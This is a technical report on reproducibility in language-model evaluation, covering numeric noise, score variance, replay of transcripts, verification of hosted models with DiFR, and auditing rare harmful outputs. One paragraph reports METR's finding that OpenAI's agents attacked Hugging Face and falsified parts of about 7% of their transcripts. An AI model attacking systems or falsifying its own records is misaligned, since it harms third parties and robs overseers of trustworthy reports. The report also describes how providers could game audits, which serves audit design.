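The team could also repeat the search within a run, and they estimated the noise between these replicas at about 0.9 puzzles. If this were the only noise, the eight runs would also have differed by about 0.9. The extra spread implies an error that all replicas in a run share:

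shared offset = √(1.86² − 0.9²) = 1.63 puzzles

Three replicas per run reduce the total error only from 1.86 to 1.71 puzzles, and unlimited replicas would still leave 1.63. The 1.86 is imprecise because it is a standard deviation from only eight runs, and its usual 95% interval is about 1.2 to 3.8 puzzles. Even 1.2 is larger than the 0.9 expected without a shared offset, so there probably was one, though its size is uncertain.

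The fixed seeds controlled the search but not the model, which ran on Google's servers. The differences between runs could therefore come from sampling noise, numeric noise or changes in the service, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did not separate. The experiment is good evidence that repeats within a run can miss a large part of the error, but it does not establish that rounding caused the offset.

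They found a bigger problem when they limited the setup to two starting programs per puzzle and no later model calls. Four repetitions on one stored set of starting programs gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.19, while three new sets gave 2.24, about twelve times as large. With the stored set, the model's output was frozen, as it would be under bitwise-deterministic inference with a fixed seed. The small spread showed that the rest of the pipeline was stable, but it was not a valid error bar for the score.

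Stored outputs are more useful in comparisons. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave the same starting programs to their search and to a baseline without search, so a lucky or unlucky set affected both methods equally. The search solved 9.2 more puzzles on average, with a standard error of 1.4.

Averaging over configurations also requires a fair sample of the configurations the evaluator cares about. Yang and colleagues tested models in ten configurations that differed in hardware (Nvidia H800, A800 and RTX 5090 GPUs) and in decoding settings, including temperature and a penalty for repeated words, and compared the results with ten runs on a single machine. For Qwen3-14B on LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation fell from 3.29 to 0.48 points, which they present as a gain in reliability.

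Part of this gain comes from averaging, since each mixed-configuration score is the average of ten results, while each score in the comparison group is a single run. Averaging ten independent runs would by itself reduce 3.29 to about 1.04. More importantly, the mean fell from 54.71 to 43.45. All ten single-machine scores were above 51, and all ten mixed scores were below 45. An evaluator who wanted to know how the model performs with normal settings would get a precise answer that is wrong by about 11 points.

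Rounding probably didn't cause this drop, because the decoding settings changed along with the hardware, and a repetition penalty can easily hurt code, which constantly repeats names and symbols. Yang and colleagues claim that averaging across diverse configurations reduces "configuration-induced bias". That is true only if users meet those configurations in roughly the same proportions. A good sample might include several chips and engines for a model that many companies host, or runs at different hours, when the server load differs, for a model with a single provider.

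### Why temperature matters

Temperature determines how strongly a small change in the logits affects the choice of token. Suppose two tokens are almost exactly tied, and numeric noise changes the gap between their logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, this moves each token's probability by about 0.25 percentage points. At temperature 0.1, it moves them by about 2.5 points. At temperature 0, it can change which token is always picked.

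Sampling therefore smooths out numeric noise. A rounding error can still change the text of a seeded run, but it changes the probability of each possible text only slightly. An evaluator who needs distributional reproducibility mainly needs to know how much these small changes can add up over a long answer.

There is a simple upper limit. Its derivation is original to this report, not taken from the cited papers, but each step uses a standard result. Suppose the same model runs in two configurations and, after any given text, each logit divided by the temperature differs between them by at most δ.

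1. **One token.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. For softmax probabilities, it equals log E[eᵈ] − E[d], where d is the difference in a token's scaled logit between the configurations and E is the average under the first configuration's probabilities. Since d always lies between −δ and δ, a result called Hoeffding's lemma limits the divergence to δ²/2.
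2. **A whole answer.** The divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. For L tokens, it is at most Lδ²/2.
3. **Any outcome.** Pinsker's inequality states that the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence. The limit is therefore √(Lδ²/4), or

change in probability ≤ δ√L / 2

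The event can be anything that depends on the text, such as a correct answer, a refusal or a particular tool call. With δ = 0.01 and L = 1,000, the limit is 0.16. An outcome with a 50% chance in one configuration must therefore have a chance between 34% and 66% in the other. The limit grows quickly with δ and with the length of the answer:

| δ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
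| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a number above 1, which is uninformative because no probability can change by more than 1. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as increasing the logit differences, since δ is the raw difference divided by the temperature. Over 1,000 tokens, a raw difference of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.16 at temperature 1, 0.53 at temperature 0.3 and no limit at 0.1. The formula covers only plain sampling, but many evaluators add a top-p cutoff, which removes the least likely tokens. A small change in logits can then move a token across the cutoff.

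How useful the limit is depends on the actual size of δ, which has rarely been measured directly. *Beyond Reproducibility* comes closest to measuring it. It ran each test prompt 50 times in BF16 alongside varying other prompts, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, but about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

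The larger figure, a shift of five percentage points, implies that δ is at least 0.1. A token's probability can change at most a quarter as fast as the gap between its logit and those of its competitors, so the gap must have changed by at least 0.2, and at least one logit must have moved by 0.1 or more. With δ = 0.1, the limit becomes useless after 400 tokens.

This matches the spacing of numbers in each format. For logits between 16 and 32, neighboring numbers are 0.125 apart in BF16, 0.016 apart in FP16 and about 0.000002 apart in FP32. If numeric noise moved each logit by one step, the limit at temperature 1 would become useless after 256 tokens in BF16 and about 16,000 tokens in FP16. In FP32, the limit for a 32,768-token answer would be about 0.0002. Errors inside the model can add up to more than one step, so these figures are optimistic.

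Evaluators can't reliably reduce δ by picking a particular batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* reports that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller ones.

The limit is a worst case, and the real effect is probably much smaller. It assumes that the model is uncertain at every token, but language models are nearly certain of most tokens, such as the second half of a long word. If the top token has a probability of 99.9%, the divergence at that step is at most about 1/250 of the δ²/2 in the derivation. The limit also assumes that rounding errors consistently favor the same outcome, but there is usually no reason for them to favor correct answers over wrong ones. Still, the mathematics cannot guarantee that BF16 noise is harmless under sampling, so evaluators need to measure actual scores.

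### Extra variance or a new sample?

Yuan and colleagues made such measurements and concluded that sampling does not solve the problem. They ran four models at temperature 0.7, with 16 and 64 runs per problem on AIME'24 and 4 on MATH500. They computed the mean accuracy in each of six configurations (two or four A100 GPUs, with batches of 8, 16 or 32) and the standard deviation of the six means, which was usually larger in BF16 than in FP32. They conclude that low precision adds variance "beyond the intended randomness" and that evaluators who use BF16 may need substantially more runs.

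However, six means would differ even without numeric noise, because each comes from a limited number of random answers. With 30 problems and n runs per problem, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of √(w / 30n), where w is the average variance of a single answer's score on a problem. If w is 0.15, this is 1.8 percentage points for 16 runs and 0.9 points for 64. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, Yuan and colleagues measured 1.7 and 0.4 points, neither of which is higher than sampling alone would predict.

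The value of 0.15 is a guess, because their paper has no results for individual problems. But w can't be larger than the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, so their average scores set a maximum for sampling noise. The table compares this maximum with the measured standard deviations on AIME'24, in percentage points.

| Model | Runs per problem | Measured, FP32 | Measured, BF16 | Maximum from sampling alone |
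|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 1.18 | 1.72 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
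| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

All eight BF16 figures are below the maximum, as are the four for MATH500. This is a weak test, because the true sampling noise may be far below its maximum. On the coding test of Zhou and colleagues, w was typically about a quarter of the maximum. The same ratio here would give about 1.1 and 0.6 points for the first model, compared with the measured 1.7 and 0.4. Each standard deviation comes from only six numbers and is typically off by about a third, so the data can't show whether BF16 adds variance.

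Shared random seeds may explain why FP32 usually had a smaller spread. Yuan and colleagues don't state whether the six configurations used the same seeds, but the results in their appendix strongly suggest that they did. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.46% in all six configurations with 16 runs, which is 55 correct answers out of 480 each time, and 11.25% in all six with 64 runs. Independent random answers would almost never match like this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 16 runs in FP32, also scored 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% for the three batch sizes on two GPUs, and the same three scores on four GPUs.

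If the seeds were the same, all six configurations drew the same random numbers, and the FP32 figures do not measure sampling noise. FP32 rounding errors were usually too small to change a token, so the configurations mostly produced the same answers. In BF16, rounding errors changed a token early in most answers, after which the rest of the text was effectively a new sample from the model's distribution. The BF16 spread therefore approaches the normal sampling spread, while the FP32 spread falls below it.

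Under this interpretation, evaluators who use BF16 do not need extra runs. The standard deviation of zero for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32 shows only that all six runs produced the same 480 answers. The score of 11.46% still has the sampling error of 480 answers, and a different seed would give a different score. A bitwise-deterministic evaluation with one fixed seed has the same limitation, because it repeats its sampling error exactly without reducing it.

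The data also allow a rough test for configuration shifts, the c term. If some configurations were consistently better than others, more runs would not eliminate the spread. Without such shifts, four times as many runs should halve it. From 16 to 64 runs, the four models' BF16 spreads fell by factors of 4.6, 1.7, 4.0 and 1.4, or about 2.6 on average. The remaining spread at 64 runs averages about half a point, and sampling could explain all of it. Any shift from batch size or GPU count was therefore probably small for these models. But all six configurations used A100 chips, so this test cannot detect shifts between different types of chip.

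A direct test would use different seeds for every run and compare the variation between configurations with the variation between runs within one configuration. Yuan and colleagues didn't do this, so their experiment doesn't rule out a small amount of added variance. They are right that evaluators shouldn't expect sampled scores to match exactly across configurations, and that more runs reduce the differences. But repeated runs can't average out the differences in their greedy results, which reach nine points on AIME'24, because greedy decoding gives each configuration only one answer per problem.

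### What repeated runs are worth

Even when averaging is valid, it may not be the best use of an evaluation budget. Zhou and colleagues measured how much precision repeated runs can add. They gave 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode to 16 models, five times with each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3. They used LeetCode's own judge to check whether each of the 15,840 solutions passed.

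On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Repeating those problems gives almost no new information, so most of the uncertainty about a model's ability comes from the choice of problems. The most that unlimited runs can reduce the variance of a single-run score, compared with the variance that remains, is

1 + w/σ²

This ratio had a median of 1.34 across 14 models and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. The pooled figures exclude two models with inconsistent settings. A confidence interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the intervals by only 2% to 23%, with a median of 14%.

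These figures are for evaluators who want to generalize to new problems. Repeating runs helps much more when the evaluator cares only about these 99 problems, for example when a company checks whether an update has broken anything that used to work. For GPT-4.1, the 95% interval from five runs was 18.2 points wide for new problems but only 4.1 points wide for the same 99 problems. The common shortcut of treating all 495 answers as independent gave an interval 8.6 points wide, about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

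Numeric noise is usually only part of w, so removing it would help even less. In a greedy rerun of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, 2.2% of outcomes flipped. Two independent runs disagree on a question with probability 2p(1 − p), so w is half the flip rate, or roughly 0.011. If σ² were 0.18, as in the example above, eliminating this noise would narrow the interval for new questions by about 3%. Long reasoning in BF16 is an exception. On AIME'24, greedy scores varied across configurations about as much as if the model had randomly resampled every answer, so w there is similar in size to ordinary sampling noise.

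Zhou and colleagues also calculated how many times to run each problem on a fixed budget:

R* = √( (w × cost of a new problem) / (σ² × cost of one answer) )

If new problems cost nothing, one run of each is best. With their typical values, repeating becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are ideal when it costs about 88 times as much. Writing a good problem and its tests can easily cost that much, so a few repeats are often reasonable. The exact number of runs matters little, because even when a problem costs 880 times as much as an answer, using five runs makes the interval only 1.3% wider than the optimum.

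They recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly to estimate w and σ², and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. But a pilot on one machine can't detect an offset shared by every run in that configuration. In their own experiment, all five runs of each problem were part of a single job at the provider, and they acknowledge that caching or changes in the service could make the runs less independent than their formula assumes. Evaluators who control their own hardware can avoid part of this problem with little extra effort by running each pilot repeat in a different configuration.

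The 2% to 23% range applies to one benchmark at a low temperature. Higher temperatures and problems of intermediate difficulty increase w, which makes repetition more useful. LeetCode's judge also adds some noise, because about 8% of the verdicts were failures for exceeding time or memory limits, and these verdicts can differ between submissions of the same code.

Comparisons between two models on the same problems can also benefit more from repetition, because the same problems tend to be difficult for both models and much of the σ² term cancels out. Suppose each model has σ² = 0.18 and w = 0.06, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across problems. With one run per problem, the variance of the difference is 0.072 from the choice of problems plus 0.12 from randomness in the answers, both divided by the number of problems. Unlimited runs could remove the second part and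 narrow the interval for the difference by 39%. Even so, when Zhou and colleagues compared neighboring models on their leaderboard using the same problems and five runs, they could not confidently rank 12 of the 15 pairs.

Averaging takes the most runs when the target is a single prompt, which can matter in safety tests. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a refusal. For an error of at most four percentage points with 80% confidence, they calculate about 28 runs, but they appear to have left out a square. Their formula gives ln(10) / (2 × 0.04²), or 720 independent runs. The formula is conservative, but an evaluator who wants to know how often a model refuses one borderline request still needs hundreds of runs, whether the variation comes from sampling or from rounding.

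## What does exact replay add to a saved transcript?

Averaging measures how often a model does something, but an audit often concerns a single output, such as a harmful answer that a developer wants to understand or an evaluator has to defend. An evaluator who saved the transcript, meaning the prompt and every token of the response, already knows what that output was. Exact replay regenerates it from the prompt, the seed and the configuration, which requires bitwise-deterministic inference and careful records. Tolerance replay requires less, because the evaluator only feeds the saved tokens back through the model and checks that each one is plausible, allowing for small rounding differences.

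### Finding the cause of a harmful output

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice during a test. To find out why, researchers want the probabilities the model gave to each token and its activations, the numbers its layers computed along the way. One forward pass over the saved transcript recomputes both at every position. Because the tokens come from the transcript, rounding differences can't change the text. The recomputed numbers differ slightly from the originals, but this rarely matters for this purpose.

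Researchers can also cut the transcript at several points and have the model continue many times from each. If 2 of 100 continuations from the end of the first paragraph are harmful, but 80 of 100 from the end of the second are, researchers should look for the cause in the second paragraph. This method needs many different continuations, so exact repetition doesn't help.

Exact replay is useful for testing whether rounding changed an answer. If two tokens were nearly tied at the point where the answer turned from refusal to compliance, recomputing the logits will reveal that. But to show that batching caused the change, researchers have to control the arithmetic, as Kadadekar did by rerunning flipped refusals with and without batch-invariant kernels.

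Exact replay can also recover text that nobody saved. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems, stores only hashes of prompts and responses by default. A hash is a short fingerprint that can confirm a copy of a text but can't reconstruct the original. An evaluator who kept the prompt, seed and configuration could regenerate a missing response and check it against the hash. Saving the response is simpler, unless it contains private data.

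Real investigations rely mainly on transcripts. The evaluation organization METR drew on about 1,300 of them for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its account of how OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants researchers conducting thorough investigations to have complete transcripts or environments and to be able to run the models and reproduce the behavior "in similar situations". Reproducing the behavior does not require reproducing the same tokens.

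### A harmful output seen once in 10,000 runs

Exact replay is most valuable when an output is rare. Suppose an evaluator sends one prompt 10,000 times, each time with a different seed, and gets one harmful answer. If the evaluator saved the seeds and used a deterministic engine, one run with the same seed reproduces that answer. Without exact replay, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the evaluator will need 10,000 more runs on average to see another harmful answer, and its text will differ.

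Replay doesn't measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, because rerunning a seed only repeats the same observation. If one run in 10,000 produces a harmful answer, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs new runs with new seeds. If the rate is p, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator wants this probability to be at most 5% when p is 0.0001:

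n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Reaching 95% confidence takes about 30,000 new runs with no harmful answer. An evaluator who also counts the original 10,000 runs has to include the harmful answer among them, and then needs about 47,000 runs in total with no second harmful answer.

Replay is also a weak test of a fix. Suppose the developer retrains the model, and the old prompt and seed now give a harmless answer. Retraining usually changes some early token, after which the rest of the answer is effectively a new draw. If harmful answers occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a new draw is harmless 99.99% of the time even if retraining left that rate unchanged, so the developer needs the 30,000 runs here too.

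Low rates matter because companies run models so many times that unlikely events can become eventual certainties (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). A test of 10,000 runs misses a 1-in-100,000 behavior about 90% of the time, but a service that gets a million such requests a day would produce it about ten times daily.

Researchers can estimate low rates with less computation than brute-force sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* splits a small probability into a chain of larger ones. For example, four stages with a 10% chance each multiply to 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each stage. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each of 1,000 queries is to elicit a behavior, measures how much this probability grows from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%,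 and extrapolates to the worst query in 100,000. These methods need many different samples or queries, which replaying one output can't supply.

### Checking which model wrote an output

A transcript from a hosted service does not prove which model wrote it. The model name is only the provider's claim, as Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest*, and the provider may be running an older version, a cheaper substitute or a quantized copy.

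An evaluator with the same weights and configuration could settle the matter by exact replay. A match on a long answer is very strong evidence, since even a quantized copy that agreed with the original on 98% of tokens would rarely reproduce 300 tokens in full. A mismatch is much weaker evidence, because an honest provider with different chips would also fail. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR, a form of tolerance replay, for this situation. It works in five steps:

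1. **Generate with a known seed.** The provider generates an answer using a seed that the verifier also knows, so both can compute the random numbers that the engine added to the logits.
2. **Feed the answer back.** The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the recorded answer as one text. A single pass produces the logits at every position, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.
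3. **Recreate the random numbers.** The verifier uses the seed to add the same random numbers to its own logits. The token with the highest total is the one the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. **Score each token.** The score is the highest total minus the total of the recorded token. It is zero if they are the same token.
5. **Average.** The verifier caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs, for example on several types of GPU.

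The customer-support agent from the first section illustrates the scoring. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives the random numbers in the third column.

| Next token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| Ask a question | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Deny request | −1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The trusted copy would choose "look up order". If the provider's record contains "escalate", the score is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it contains "deny request", the score is 2.80, and the provider probably used a different model, seed or setting. The verifier continues from the recorded token, so one mismatch doesn't affect the scores of later tokens.

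Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on deliberately misconfigured servers, using three models and 2,000 prompts for each. The table shows the results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each number is the probability that a batch of tokens from the misconfigured server gets a worse score than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The "8-bit cache" server stored the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits.

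| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The wrong-seed results are the most relevant to a single disputed answer. An answer generated with the wrong seed is still a sample from the right model, yet DiFR can almost always detect it from 100 tokens. An invented answer should usually be at least as easy to detect. Subtle changes such as the 8-bit cache take thousands of tokens to detect, so DiFR can show that there is a problem with a provider's batch of answers without showing which answers are affected.

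The average score did not reliably detect the small temperature change, even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed a simulated bug that picked randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. A score focused on rare, large gaps detected that bug perfectly at 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software, DiFR detected even the smallest changes within a few thousand tokens. Reducing numeric noise therefore makes tolerance replay more sensitive.

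Setting the threshold requires a judgment about which differences are acceptable. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly in a different engine, Hugging Face's library, its average score was 0.06, slightly worse than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights in vLLM. However, the 4-bit model more often chose tokens that the trusted copy had ruled out entirely (1.1% against 0.2%). They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest baseline and argue that users must decide whether such differences count as noise. That is reasonable, but a provider who fails the test can dispute the baseline.

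### Commercial providers and ways to cheat

At temperature 0, DiFR needs no shared seed, so anyone can use it on a hosted open-weight model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the services' DiFR scores with those of their own BF16, FP8 and 4-bit copies.

Groq's scores were close to the BF16 copy's and SiliconFlow's were close to the FP8 copy's, consistent with the format each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their gap. A high score is therefore evidence that a service runs something different from the reference, but not necessarily a worse model.

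A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the real model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting. Verifiers can catch this only if providers accept seeds and disclose their sampling procedure. Wu and colleagues describe a more general trick, in which the provider guesses which requests are audits and sends only those to the genuine model. A public list of test questions makes this easy, and keeping the list secret only delays it. Exact replay has the same weakness because it verifies only the answers the evaluator checks.

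A related method by Karvonen's team compares compressed activations instead of tokens. It detects 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens, but it can't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write anything, run it through the real model and submit the resulting activations. Both methods require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. The team didn't test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

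Cryptographic proofs could let a verifier check an answer without rerunning the model. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that a provider computed an answer bit for bit, with a verifier that recomputes the seed and the random draws. Such proofs have required a lot of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

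*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the server commits to the logits behind each token choice and proves how far they are from those of a full-precision model. The paper calls exact reproduction infeasible because numeric noise is unavoidable. That claim is too strong for a fixed configuration, where Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers, but reasonable for a provider that uses mixed hardware.

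### Settling a dispute

A developer may deny that its model gave a particular answer, or suspect that an evaluator changed the transcripts behind a bad score. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* favors a trail of hashes over "an unverifiable claim of bit-exact output". Hashes are easy to compute and work with any model, but they only show that a text hasn't changed since someone hashed it. They help in a dispute if the other side received them when they were made, but they still don't show that the model wrote the text.

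Tolerance replay can show this for a long passage, but not for a single word. When two tokens are nearly tied, someone could swap one for the other and barely change the score. Large gaps also occur in honest runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap of roughly 1.8 or more. If a dispute depends on whether a model answered "yes" or "no", exact replay may be the only way to settle it, but both sides have to agree on the configuration beforehand.

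*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a useful procedure, though it is designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model (train it further) on their data. The company seals a record of its training steps before the verifier picks steps at random and recomputes them bit for bit, so the company can't know in advance which steps will be checked. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the first seven chosen steps matched and the verifier stopped at the eighth. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

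An evaluator could do the same by sealing all transcripts, seeds and configuration details before the developer picks some to replay. If the evaluator had altered 5% of the transcripts, 50 random replays would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one.

Even a perfect replay can mislead if one side chose the seed. Someone could try 10,000 seeds, publish the one that gives a harmful answer, and pass every replay check, even though the answer isn't typical of the model. Agreeing before the test on a rule for generating seeds prevents this.

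### Regression tests

Engineers run regression tests after a software change to check that everything else still works as before. Exact replay is best suited to this use, because any difference shows that something changed. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists automated software testing, evaluation and auditing among the select tasks that require determinism.

They also show why exact comparison is useless with ordinary inference. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under a realistic load. Answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly any of the text matched after the first difference. A test that failed on any difference would therefore fail constantly, and adding a tolerance would make it miss bugs that change the numbers by less than that amount.

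However, a difference is not necessarily a fault. A faster kernel that adds numbers in a new order will fail an exact test even if accuracy stays the same. After such a change, engineers have to compare scores statistically and then save new reference outputs, as they do for every new version of the model.

Saved transcripts are enough to test the software around a model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions. A developer can then run a changed tool live while the model's earlier replies come from the record. In one of the six recorded failures, the agent misread a trade of about $1,000 as an order for 1,000 shares and sold about $190,000 worth. In all six cases, the tests rejected the faulty tool and passed the corrected one.

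Chawla and Koul then introduced 192 small errors into the corrected tools, and the tests caught 51. Another 110 had no effect on the recorded cases, and 31 changed only details that the tests ignored, so the tests caught every error that let the unsafe action through. The failures were small examples that they built with simulated model replies, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how many bugs it would catch in practice. Because the model's replies come from the record, this kind of test also can't reveal whether an updated model would make the same mistake.

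### Replaying an agent's run

To replay an agent's run exactly, an evaluator must reproduce everything the agent saw as well as the model's arithmetic. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for a reliable replay. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed, and the agent's software must behave the same way given the same inputs. The record must include every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. Finally, the replay must check that each request matches the recorded one before returning the recorded result. In practice, the evaluator has to save or control several things besides the model and prompt:

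| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sampler state | If one random generator serves the whole run, one extra draw changes all later draws |
| Tool results | A search engine or database may return something different today |
| Clock | Dates and timestamps enter the model's context |
| File state | An earlier attempt may have changed or deleted files |
| Order of events | Tools that run in parallel may finish in a different order |

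Several systems handle parts of this list. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model and tool response under a hash of the request, and its strict mode flags code that reads the clock. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's files, returns recorded results up to a chosen point, and then lets the agent run live.

These systems replay the model's saved replies without recomputing them. This is enough to debug an agent, but it doesn't test whether the model would produce those replies. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, doesn't claim to replay hosted models exactly. Its "exact" mode only reports whether the record has a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call, without rerunning anything.

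When an evaluator recomputes the replies, the agent may send its tools different requests. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a list of saved tool results is not enough in that case. Even one changed token in a search query can cause this problem. Bitwise-deterministic inference prevents it, since the model makes the same requests when it receives the same inputs. Recomputing a whole run therefore requires both deterministic inference and recorded tool results.

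### When replay stops working

Exact replay has a limited lifespan. Even with its deterministic settings, vLLM's *Reproducibility* promises identical results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Transcripts last longer:

| Change since the original run | Saved transcript | Tolerance replay | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type of GPU | Still readable | Works, with a wider margin | No guarantee |
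| Updated engine | Still readable | Works, with a wider margin | No guarantee |
| Provider retires a closed model | Still readable | Impossible for outsiders | Impossible for outsiders |

Evaluators can archive an old engine version, but keeping old GPUs running for years is harder, and they cannot control when a company retires a hosted model. So they need to save full transcripts even if they can replay everything on the day of the test.

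### How exact an audit needs to be

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, is mainly concerned with training, and wants outsiders to be able to check that a released model came from its stated data and code. He argues that the need for determinism depends on the governance requirement, so policymakers should ask which parts of the process must be deterministic to meet it, and at what cost. Where full determinism isn't feasible, he wants developers to state a "reproducibility budget", which consists of an acceptable numerical tolerance and a statistical test for it.

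*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) similarly defines three levels of commitment for AI agents: full, statistical and none. Its statistical level compares the characters in two outputs and accepts prose with a match of at least 0.10. Outputs from different providers had an average match of 0.114, which the paper wrongly describes as well below the threshold. On those figures, the tolerance is loose enough that a substitute model could often pass, which defeats the purpose of the check. DiFR is much harder to fool because it uses the model's logits and the seed instead of surface similarity.

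What auditors publish can also determine how exact their runs need to be. Hatta proposes that independent bodies rerun open models and publish hashes of the results. A single different token changes the whole hash, so this only works if everyone uses bitwise-deterministic inference in the same configuration. If the same bodies published full outputs, others could check them by tolerance replay on different hardware. A regulator who requires harmful answers to be rarer than 1 in 10,000 can test this without either method, using about 30,000 independent runs with no harmful answers.

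## Can bitwise determinism be had today, and what does it cost?

Evaluators can get bitwise-deterministic inference today if they run an open-weight model on their own hardware and keep the configuration fixed. Thinking Machines Lab introduced batch-invariant kernels for language models in 2025, and vLLM and SGLang now offer them as a setting. Computing in 32 bits comes close to determinism, and two research systems, LLM-42 and BlockLock, achieve it without new kernels. The slowdown ranges from under 1% to well over 100%, and on some models the deterministic settings don't produce identical logits.

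### Batch-invariant kernels

To keep the order of addition the same at every batch size, Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three operations in a language model that involve long sums:

- **Normalization**, which rescales the numbers for each token. One core adds up each token's numbers alone, even if other cores sit idle.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU runs one compiled version of the kernel for every batch size, where an ordinary library would switch to a different version for small batches.
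- **Attention**, which combines information from earlier tokens. This sum is often too long for one core, so the kernel cuts it into blocks of a fixed size. For 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might make four blocks of 250 because four cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three blocks of 256 and one of 232.

An engine may also process a long prompt in pieces. The attention kernel therefore stores new tokens alongside the old ones before it starts adding, so the blocks begin in the same places whether or not the prompt is split.

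The fixed order wastes some of the GPU's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Default vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. The lab had not tried hard to optimize the kernels, and it reported a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication. Gond and colleagues later measured a 63% loss in peak speed on an H100, because the kernel doesn't use several features of newer chips.

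### 32-bit arithmetic

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, running the whole model in FP32 nearly eliminated the spread in benchmark scores, but it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the GPU multiplies with it. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32 but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since every calculation still happens in 32 bits.

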